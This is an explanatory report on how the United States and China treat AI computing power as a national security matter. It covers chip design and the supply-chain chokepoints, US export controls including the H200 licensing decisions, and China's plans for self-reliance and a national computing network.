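# Computing power as a national security matter in the United States and China, and what it means for allied states

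## Computing power, the chips that supply it and the countries that make them

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity to carry out the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. The United States and China both treat these chips and data centres as matters of national security. The United States restricts who may buy the chips, while China restricts exports of some minerals that chipmakers need and steers Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. Companies in half a dozen countries share the work of making an AI chip, so measures by either government usually also affect third parties, such as a Dutch toolmaker, a Korean memory company or a data centre operator in the Gulf.

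Governments focus on hardware partly because they can control it. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, Egan (2025) points out that algorithms and know-how spread easily, while compute is physical and comes from a narrow supply chain. However, a rival can still do more with the same hardware as algorithms improve. Egan reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability about every eight months, although each new level still takes more compute than the last.

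### What an AI chip does

Most of the work inside an AI model consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, over and over. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that do this side by side, whereas an ordinary processor handles a few complicated instructions at a time.

Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) began as chips for video games and remain the most flexible kind of AI chip. Programmers use them through CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers know best. Google designs its tensor processing units (TPUs) together with its own networks and models. The line now has one chip for training and another, with more memory bandwidth, for running models, according to Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative. Huawei relies increasingly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to manufacture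 them, and Huawei's software is far less mature than CUDA. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the Chinese developer DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

A fast processor is of little use if data reach it slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of ordinary memory dies (DRAM) stacked on top of one another right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, and the chip must read all of it from memory to produce one token (a word or part of a word). Nvidia rates the memory of its H100, a common yardstick that first shipped in 2022, at 3.35 terabytes a second, so the reading takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at two operations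 per parameter, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. By this rough estimate, the processor would be idle more than 99 percent of the time with a single user. Operators reduce the idle time by serving many users with each pass through the parameters, but each additional user's conversation also takes up memory.

HBM is also hard to make in quantity, and Epoch AI considers it the tightest limit on Huawei's current chip output. Huawei released one version of its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, that probably uses a slower, more plentiful kind of memory. It is intended for processing the user's prompt, the stage of running a model that depends least on memory bandwidth.

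Training and running a large model both take many chips linked together. Epoch AI estimates that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Each chip works on a slice of the model or the data, and the chips must keep exchanging results, so slow links leave expensive processors idle. Running a large model also takes multiple chips because the model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes thirteen H100s just to store the model.

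The companies build these clusters differently. Nvidia joins 72 GPUs in a rack. Each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in its rack, but only 100 gigabytes a second to GPUs in other racks. Google's largest units hold 9,600 TPUs. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by joining more of them, 384 in its current system and 8,192 in one due at the end of 2026. Huawei does not publish figures on how well chips at opposite ends of the larger system communicate, so that system's real performance is hard to judge.

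### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

American export rules set their licence thresholds largely in total processing performance (TPP). The definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau, BIS for short, is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Its formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

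MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions. The TPP formula doubles this figure because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number being multiplied. Datasheets already count both operations, so TPP is in practice the advertised speed times the bit length.

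Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Nvidia (2024) notes in the chip's datasheet that the figure without sparsity is half as high, and BIS counts only this lower figure. It is about 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same. Where different bit lengths give different results, BIS uses the highest.

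By the same calculation, Nvidia's B300, which performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, has a TPP of 54,000. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's Ascend 950 gives a TPP of 8,000, about half that of an H100. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD* page implies slightly less, listing 58.8 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second for a cabinet of 64 chips, or roughly 7,400 TPP each.

TPP, the official measure, counts only peak arithmetic. The B300's TPP is nearly seven times that of the Ascend 950, but its memory bandwidth is only twice that of the better-equipped version of the Ascend chip. For work that depends on memory, the gap on paper is therefore much smaller than the gap in TPP. Weak software widens the gap in practice, because it keeps a chip further below its theoretical peak.

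### The supply chain and its chokepoints

Some steps in making AI chips are chokepoints, meaning that so few suppliers can perform them that whoever controls those suppliers can cut others off. Market share is an initial sign of a chokepoint, but the time a buyer would need to find or build a substitute matters more.

**Design (United States).** Voronoi's *Ranked* charts AI chip sales in the last quarter of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. Nvidia supplied 65.5 percent of the total. Google, AMD and Amazon bring the American share to about 97 percent, and Huawei accounts for the other 3 percent or so. The chart omits smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* attributes the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity to the same five companies. Design is a weaker chokepoint than one might infer from these shares, because Google, Amazon and Huawei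 have all shown that a rich company can design its own AI chip. It is harder to get the chip manufactured and to get developers to write software for it.

**Lithography (Netherlands).** A chip factory, or fab, uses light to print circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells, making lithography the clearest chokepoint in the chain. China's SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it has to print the same layer several times with older equipment, which is slower and costs more. Epoch AI's figures show that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the Taiwanese process used to make Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

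**Other tools (United States and Japan).** Fabs also need machines to deposit, etch and inspect each layer. The main suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. If one of these firms refused to sell, it would matter less than if ASML did, because several companies compete in many of these categories and Chinese toolmakers are gaining ground. A joint refusal by American and Japanese suppliers would be more serious for a leading-edge fab.

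**Fabrication (Taiwan).** Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips to other companies' designs. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives it 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of Samsung with 5.9 percent and SMIC with 5.4 percent. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, uses a broader market definition that includes companies making their own non-memory chips, and expects TSMC's share to be 44 percent for the year. Both figures include older and simpler chips, so neither is quite the right measure for AI. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at roughly 90 percent. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory. A new plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. TSMC now makes advanced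 chips in Arizona, but customers have already booked the whole output of a fourth plant there, on which construction had not begun by May 2026.

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the two South Korean ones hold more than four-fifths of the market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50 percent in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33 percent and the American firm Micron at 18 percent. China's CXMT rose from 4 to 10 percent of the wider DRAM market in a year but does not yet appear in the HBM ranking. According to CNAS, HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard memory, which makes a shortage slow to resolve.

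China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium, much of its germanium and most of its refined rare earths. The processors in AI chips are mainly silicon, but these materials go into the power electronics, optical links and precision motors used alongside the processors and in the machines that make them. The ores are not especially rare, and other countries could build refineries, but doing so would take years and they would have to compete with Chinese prices. This gives China control of another chokepoint for now.

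### From trade good to security matter

Many goods come from a few suppliers without being treated as a security matter. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explain how that can change in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), an influential book and a central text of securitisation theory. They argue that an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued, often the state, and the relevant audience accepts the claim. Acceptance then justifies measures that ordinary politics would not. Until the audience accepts it, the claim is only a "securitising move". The theory does not try to determine whether the threat is real.

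Chips fit this account fairly well. A government that blocks exports for commercial reasons has to answer to its trading partners and its own exporters, but their objections lose much of their force once it frames the good as a security matter. In a small example from the 2023 BIS rule, one commenter warned that extending American authority to less sensitive foreign-made goods would lead manufacturers abroad to design out American parts and drive partners away from American suppliers. BIS declined to narrow its rules, citing national security and foreign policy concerns. The fit is looser in one respect, because Buzan and his co-authors had exceptional measures in mind, while chip controls have become a routine of licence forms, technical thresholds and rounds of public comment.

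The national security framing explains why a government feels entitled to act, and Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019) explains where it gets the means. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because each new participant gains most by joining where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example of the chokepoint effect is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service for banks, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. A state with a hub on its territory can use it in these ways only if it also has the laws and agencies to direct it.

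That condition matters for chips because the company that controls a chokepoint and the government that uses it may be in different countries. ASML is Dutch, but it makes the light sources for its EUV machines in California, and the US government claims authority over many foreign goods that depend on American technology. A bank cut off from the SWIFT messaging network loses the service at once, but a country cut off from new AI chips still has the ones it has installed and feels the loss over years as they age. Customers who rent chips in someone else's data centre are closer to the bank's position, since the operator can close their account in a day.

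Using a hub to restrict other countries can also weaken the hub. Egan, who favours strong controls on China, warns that relying too heavily on restrictions may alienate allies and encourage supply chains outside American control.

### Buyers, makers and hosts

These pressures affect both America's treaty allies, such as Japan and the Netherlands, and its partners without a defence treaty, such as Taiwan, Singapore and the Gulf states.

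Nearly all allied states import AI chips or rent time on them, and depend on American designers and the US government's permission. They are concerned about whether they will be supplied, on what terms, and whether the US government might later reverse its decisions.

The makers are a much smaller group, chiefly the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Both Washington and Beijing need what they make, which gives them bargaining power and exposes them to demands from both sides. To deny China a tool or a memory chip that an allied company makes, the United States has to get that company's government to agree or apply American law to the company, and either way the ally loses the sales.

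Host countries provide land, electricity and often capital for data centres whose customers are largely foreign. CNAS reports that most American chip exports involve American firms building data centres abroad, and those firms decide how to use the computing power. A host may therefore have little control over the many chips on its territory. The United Arab Emirates is the most prominent case, with plans from May 2025 for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Egan proposes that Australia and the United Kingdom take on a similar role to relieve electricity shortages in the United States. Hosts must also consider who is using the chips, which is seldom a concern for a country buying them for itself. A customer in China can run its calculations in a data centre elsewhere without importing any chips, and BIS was already worried about this in 2023.

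Many states hold more than one of these positions. South Korea makes memory for Nvidia's chips and buys the finished chips, so a dispute over what its companies sell to China can affect its own supply of computing power.

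## Why the United States treats computing power as a security matter

American officials have given three main reasons for limiting China's access to computing power: the Chinese military could use it, the United States needs to stay ahead in the most capable AI, and control of a chokepoint gives Washington leverage. These reasons often appear in the same document, but they support different policies. A government worried about weapons design would want almost no chips to reach China, while one that wants leverage has to be willing to sell some.

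### The official reasons, 2022 to 2025

The controls began on 7 October 2022, under President Biden. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and logistics, improve autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, and refine the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also objected to China's use of AI to monitor its citizens. Exporters needed a licence to send the chips to China, and BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them.

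BIS also cited China's policy of military-civil fusion to explain why it did not simply bar sales to the Chinese military. Under that policy, Beijing works to remove the barriers between civilian companies and the defence industry, which makes it hard for sellers to know whether a product will be put to a forbidden use. Earlier controls generally applied only when the seller knew of such a use.

Three weeks before the rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (2022), had set out a broader aim in a speech to a technology policy group. The United States had long used a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors, but Sullivan now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. This aim applies to civilian technology too, since a Chinese chatbot company with no links to the army would also narrow the lead. Sullivan added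 that sanctions had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips into military equipment, and concluded that export controls could be a "new strategic asset" against adversaries.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the controls in October 2023, it connected the military argument more directly to AI, because advanced chips train AI models that can help design and operate weapons. BIS also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress found that national security requires American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. Supporters of chip sales can appeal to the same finding, because American chip companies need revenue to stay ahead. BIS wrote that it had tried not to undercut American technology leadership.

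President Trump's administration kept the policy of denial and added one of promotion. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, called denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". It proposed checking the location of exported chips and controlling more parts of chipmaking machines. Allies were to adopt American controls and "not backfill", meaning not sell China what American firms were barred from selling. If allies backfilled anyway, the plan suggested using tariffs and the foreign direct product rule, under which Washington claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology.

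The plan also called for exporting the "full AI technology stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". CNAS (2025) saw this as a marked change from the Biden administration, which had relied heavily on restricting chips.

### Military use

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, makes the military argument by comparing AI sales to China with sales of fighter jets. The Star's *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China could make* (2026) reports that he said in May 2026 that the United States does not sell F-35s to China because it does not want China "to be on par" militarily, not because it wants Lockheed to fail.

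The analogy fits poorly with some important military work, which needs few chips by commercial standards. Nvidia rates its H200, the chip at the centre of the current dispute, at 67 trillion operations a second in the high-precision arithmetic that physical simulations use. On paper, about 15,000 of them would reach a quintillion operations a second, the speed of the "exascale" supercomputers that worried BIS in 2022. A real machine would need more, because no program runs at the theoretical peak. Even so, a single large company's order would include enough chips, and China was already developing exascale machines when the controls began. A limit on the number of chips therefore does little to prevent weapons simulation unless it is close to zero.

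Other military uses, such as sifting intelligence or running AI for large numbers of drones, could take far more computing power. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to a Senate committee for the Hudson Institute, David Feith (2026) points to Israel's strikes on individual Iranian commanders in 2025 and Ukraine's drone raid on Russian bombers. He gives no figure for the computing power behind either operation, so these examples show why armies want AI but not how many chips it requires.

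CNAS offers a better reason to worry about the volume of chip exports. In a country short of chips, even exported chips that stay with civilian companies add to the total supply and so free other chips for the military. This argument is hard to test, but it applies to any large sale, whoever the buyer is.

### A lead in frontier AI

The second argument concerns the most capable AI models, whoever uses them. Feith expects computing power to decide the race, because developers with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. He grants that China has excellent engineers, plentiful energy and a government willing to spend, but notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described the shortage of advanced chips as a major constraint. This evidence is fairly persuasive, since companies are usually reluctant to tell customers that they are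 short of capacity.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes how much the hardware matters. The London institute's paper argues that developers increasingly make progress through better algorithms and model design, and that DeepSeek released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. It adds that countries also compete on how quickly they adopt AI across the economy, and smaller models are often good enough for that.

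The DeepSeek example shows that a capable developer can stay close behind the leaders despite a shortage of chips. It is weaker evidence that such a developer could take the lead, because American companies can use the same efficient methods on more hardware. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

The controls, then, mostly delay China. If the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months, as researchers at Epoch AI have estimated, a model out of China's reach today would take a quarter as much compute sixteen months later. Whether such a delay justifies the controls depends on how much a government expects to gain from being first. Someone who expects AI to transform military power within a few years will value the delay far more than someone who expects slow adoption. Sullivan's formula of the largest possible lead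 doesn't specify how large a lead is enough.

### Leverage from a chokepoint

Feith calls computing power "China's principal chokepoint in the AI race". His clearest example of a successful control is the one on EUV lithography, where American coordination with the Netherlands since 2019 has helped keep China from making leading-edge chips at scale.

That is an example of denial. Leverage in the ordinary sense means offering to restore supply in return for something, or threatening to cut it off. The evidence for leverage is weaker. Sullivan drew his lesson from Russia, which depends on imported chips and has little control over the chip supply chain. China, by contrast, makes some of its own chips and refines minerals that American industry needs. Feith himself reports that in 2025 the Trump administration shelved a rule extending restrictions to firms at least half owned by blacklisted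 companies, after Beijing threatened retaliation.

Leverage can also weaken over time, because a country that fears losing its supply has good reason to build a substitute. Chatham House thinks it is a mistake to treat chips as a permanent chokepoint. The Americans who favour selling more chips base their case on the same concern.

### The case for selling widely

Nvidia and David Sacks, who served as White House special adviser on AI and crypto, are the best-known advocates of the rival view, that keeping other countries dependent on American technology is the better security policy. They argue that developers write software for the chips they have, which makes it harder to switch to other chips later. They also argue that sales fund the next generation of American chips, and that if American companies leave a market, Huawei gains the customers, revenue and experience it needs to improve.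 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made a similar case in a television interview in July 2025, saying that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them addicted to the American technology stack, while keeping the best chips back.

Few people in Washington oppose the argument when it is applied to allies and neutral countries. In the Action Plan, the White House calls a failure to meet foreign demand "an unforced error" that would send these countries to America's rivals. CNAS, which opposes sales to China, agrees, and compares the risk to what happened with 5G, where the United States pioneered the underlying technology but Huawei built much of the world's equipment. The plan is less reassuring for buyers, because its stated aim is to stop rivals from making allies dependent on adversary technology, but it would make them dependent on American technology instead.

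Feith disputes that selling American chips to China would persuade it to give up making its own. He argues that Beijing came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and high-speed rail without comparable American controls to provoke it. He also rejects market share in China as a measure of success, because more American chips would help Chinese companies train better models and build stronger cloud services, which they could sell to third countries. CNAS adds that chips alone do not create lasting dependence.

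China's behaviour partly supports both sides. In 2026 Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H200, apparently to protect demand for Chinese chips. That suggests Nvidia is right that American chips would take business from Huawei. It also suggests that the Chinese government sees this and will not let its companies become dependent on American chips.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

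Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China. Its processor was slow enough to stay within American export limits, but its fast memory made it useful for running large models. The Trump administration blocked H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips in China.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed the H200, a much stronger chip that American companies also use. According to ArcaMax, he wrote on social media that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America".

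The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the formal terms on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, which has the same processor as the H100, is within both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is only just within them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of 54,000, far above the limit. BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples and does not tie the limits to any military or AI capability, so it probably set them to include these two products.

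An exporter must also meet several conditions:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the quantity shipped for use in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order for use in the United States, or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
- The sale must comply with the existing bans on military use, and the Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, including those who rent the chips over a network.
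- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample from each shipment on American soil.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States, although TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Chips bound for China therefore have to enter the United States first, where the government can charge a tariff on them. Chatham House calls the payment a 25 percent tariff, while the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* describes it as up to 25 percent of the revenue. The distinction matters because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

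The rule fits poorly with the reasons BIS gave in 2022. BIS argued then that military-civil fusion made it hard to know where a product would end up, but it now relies partly on promises about where products will go. BIS also wrote that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, a much more modest aim than the earlier one of keeping the largest possible lead. Nvidia had already moved on to its Blackwell chips and was preparing their successor, Vera Rubin, so selling the H200 is close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected.

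### What BIS has licensed and Nvidia has delivered

The United States approved far more exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China than were delivered. Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July 2026 he told Congress that very few of the chips had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

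The first sizeable shipments came that summer. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

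Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in its third quarter. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that would be roughly 80,000 to 96,000 chips. But by 18 November Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China and was leaving such sales out of its forecast, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

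The next day, Mast made the full scale of the approvals public by using his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to release the licence records. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), covers applications for both Nvidia and AMD chips. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about a quarter, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries received permission for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000.

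Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, so their approvals do not show that BIS ignored a warning. But they do show how hard it is to identify safe customers, as BIS had argued about military-civil fusion.

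By this rough estimate, Nvidia's third-quarter sales were about a tenth of the approved total. Because BIS had already given permission, Beijing's reluctance explains the low number at least as much as American caution does.

### Can a security good be a bargaining chip?

Governments bargain over security. In arms control, each side gives up weapons because the other side's concession makes its own country safer. The United States could defend selling chips to China in the same way if China gave up something of similar value to American security. Selling them in return for a payment to the US Treasury is harder to defend this way, because the money does not reduce the danger that the chips are supposed to pose.

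Chatham House makes a different criticism, that both the Biden and Trump administrations have seen chips as a prize to withhold or trade when AI progress depends less and less on hardware alone. It also criticizes the changes of course. Trump relaxed controls while Congress tried to tighten them, which Chatham House calls "the worst of both worlds" for the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and other partners that have to plan around American policy. Besides controlling chips, it wants the United States and its partners to limit very large training runs and check who uses advanced models through the cloud.

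The administration answers that the most advanced chips remain off limits, and BIS says the conditions on the H200 protect American security. Officials also defend the president's freedom to negotiate. Mast's proposed AI Overwatch Act would write limits on chip exports into law and give Congress notice of sensitive licences. ArcaMax reported that Sacks endorsed a post saying the bill "handicaps Trump's ability" to position the United States against China. Kessler also said in July that actual exports were trivial.

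The argument about presidential discretion is the most serious of these. A president who cannot offer chips has less to trade in a dispute over rare earths, for example. But discretion also weakens Washington's case when it asks allies to give up sales to China on security grounds. A Dutch or Japanese official can reasonably ask why a danger that justified a ban in April was acceptable in July.

Many members of Trump's party took the original security claim more seriously than he did. Mast's committee approved his bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 (Roll Call, 2026). At a hearing that month, expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that better access to American chips could greatly strengthen its AI and military programmes (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*, 2026). In securitisation theory's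 terms, the audience had accepted the claim and still accepted it after the government began to make exceptions.

The administration's language has become more dramatic. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and officials have since used the term when announcing chip rules. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. The new name does not change what exporters may sell, though it makes rules about ordinary server chips sound more important.

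### Scarcity and the order of the queue

A newer argument against selling chips to China is that every chip sent there is one fewer for the United States and its allies, whatever China would do with it. CNAS made this argument in May 2026, saying that chip production had become the tightest limit on building data centres. TSMC's chief executive had said demand for its most advanced processes was about three times what the company could supply. Renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier, although chips normally become cheaper to rent as they age.

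CNAS argues that selling H200s to China can reduce American supply even if American companies want only newer chips, because old and new chips compete for the same wafer capacity, high-bandwidth memory and packaging. When H200 sales to China stalled in March 2026, for example, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin chips, for which it had firm orders from American customers. CNAS therefore doubts that any exporter could honestly certify, as BIS requires, that sales to China take nothing from American supply.

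"One fewer" is only an approximation. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a B300 carries 288, so where memory is the bottleneck, every two H200s made for China mean about one fewer B300 for American buyers. On paper, China gains a TPP of about 32,000 and American buyers lose 54,000. The argument may also stop applying once supply catches up with demand. TSMC's chief executive expected that to happen in 2027, although the head of the memory maker SK Hynix thought that shortages could last until 2030.

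The scarcity argument is a problem for allied states because it applies to any foreign buyer. CNAS makes an exception for allies, mainly because the American firms behind most chip exports need the extra land and electricity abroad. This reasoning supports exports to an American cloud company in Norway or Japan more strongly than exports to a Norwegian or Japanese government that wants its own chips.

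The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks proposed in 2025, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The bill also declared a wider policy of restricting exports to any foreign buyer while American buyers were still waiting, which would have given American companies priority over allies. Nvidia objected that it never deprived American customers to serve others. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December.

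The January 2026 rule keeps a similar order of priority. Exporters must certify that selling chips to China will not delay American customers' orders for use in the United States. The certification does not cover orders from allied governments, or from American companies that want the chips for data centres abroad.

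## Why China treats computing power as a security matter

Under the American rules, every foreign buyer depends on the US government to allow chip shipments. Chinese officials see that dependence as the danger and self-reliance as the remedy. They also regard computing power as infrastructure that the state should plan, much like the electricity grid. They therefore talk far more about no longer needing American chips than about keeping chips from the United States. Beijing has restricted some of the same chips that Washington restricts, but its reason is to reduce this dependence.

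### Dependence as a vulnerability

Chinese leaders worried about depending on foreign technology before the United States imposed its chip controls. In a speech on cybersecurity in April 2016, President Xi Jinping called reliance on others for core technology China's greatest hidden danger. Two years later the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had violated American sanctions. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks and recovered only after President Trump agreed to a settlement. The case did not involve AI, but it showed Chinese officials that losing access to American suppliers could halt a large company's operations.

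*Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, EUCLERA's English translation of the Chinese government's programme for those years, warns of "hegemony and power politics" in its opening chapters and tells officials to pursue development and security together and prepare for worst-case scenarios. Chapter 12, on computing power, deals mostly with supply, cost and planning. Its clearest security aim is an "independent, controllable, and coordinated hardware–software ecosystem". In Chinese policy language, "controllable" technology is technology that a foreign supplier or government cannot cut off.

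*Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum hosted at Stanford, compares the new plan with the previous one. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that officials drafted the earlier plan before the main American controls and treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernisation. He finds the new plan sharper and more driven by security. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six. The American controls probably made Beijing's policy more urgent, but Xi's 2016 speech suggests that they did not create it. That supports Feith's view that selling China more chips would not persuade it to stop making its own.

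Chinese writers are fairly open about which foreign technologies China depends on. In *From scale to strength*, an article for the state-run China Daily, Sun (2026) names foreign high-end chips as a primary vulnerability. Sun, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives nearly as much weight to software, because Nvidia's CUDA platform has two decades of work and millions of developers behind it.

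The software gap helps to explain why China would turn away some foreign chips despite its shortage. More factories would not by themselves bring developers to Chinese platforms. Software improves when many people use it and report its faults, and few developers will switch while they can still buy Nvidia chips.

### Computing power as public infrastructure

Chinese planners also have an economic reason to care about computing power. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), a Chinese government document translated by CSET, defines computing power as a "new productive force" that combines calculation, network capacity and data storage. This definition is broader than the usual American one, which centres on chips.

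In April 2026 China's leadership made the computing network one of six national networks, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, underground urban pipes and logistics, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). A month later Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for stronger central planning of the network (Xinhua's *Chinese vice-premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026)).

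The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning commission, expects 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that the commission expects companies to provide most of the money, so the figure is a forecast rather than a state budget. The commission expects another 5 trillion yuan to go into underground pipes, and the government also hopes the six networks will raise domestic demand. Beijing would therefore have reasons to build data centres even without American controls.

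The NDRC has also said that market forces will play the decisive role in the computing network, as Zhang (2026) reported in China Daily. That leaves the state to decide where data centres go, connect them, write technical standards and choose the chips for projects it helps to fund.

Xinhua puts China's "intelligent computing" capacity, the part suited to AI, at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. An exaflop is a quintillion operations a second. Chinese statistics usually count 16-bit operations, and on that basis the total equals about 2.2 million Nvidia H100 chips running at their theoretical peak. The figure does not distinguish Chinese chips from foreign ones, or chips in use from idle ones. Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026) reports that, according to the NDRC, the first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made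 AI chips was in use by mid-2026.

### How the national computing network is meant to work

Most demand for computing comes from eastern China, where new data centres are expensive to build. Western regions have plenty of land and energy but fewer customers. Under "East Data, West Computing", a programme launched in early 2022, the government steers data centres into eight hub regions. Some hubs are in the west and north, such as Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. Others surround the big eastern cities, because some computing has to be done close to its users.

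The national integrated computing power network is supposed to join these hubs to one another and to centres elsewhere. A customer could then buy computing power much as it buys electricity, without choosing the plant. Wang and Wu (2026), in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, an article from the party newspaper People's Daily, describe the main parts of the system, which work roughly in this order:

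1. Data centre operators pool their machines by connecting them to shared platforms. Common technical standards let one system recognise centres that have different owners and different kinds of chips.
2. A monitoring system shows where the capacity is and how much of it is in use. Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen hosts the test platform.
3. Scheduling software sorts each job by its urgency, its budget and the chips it needs. Remote surgery goes to the front, while training a large model or rendering a film can wait.
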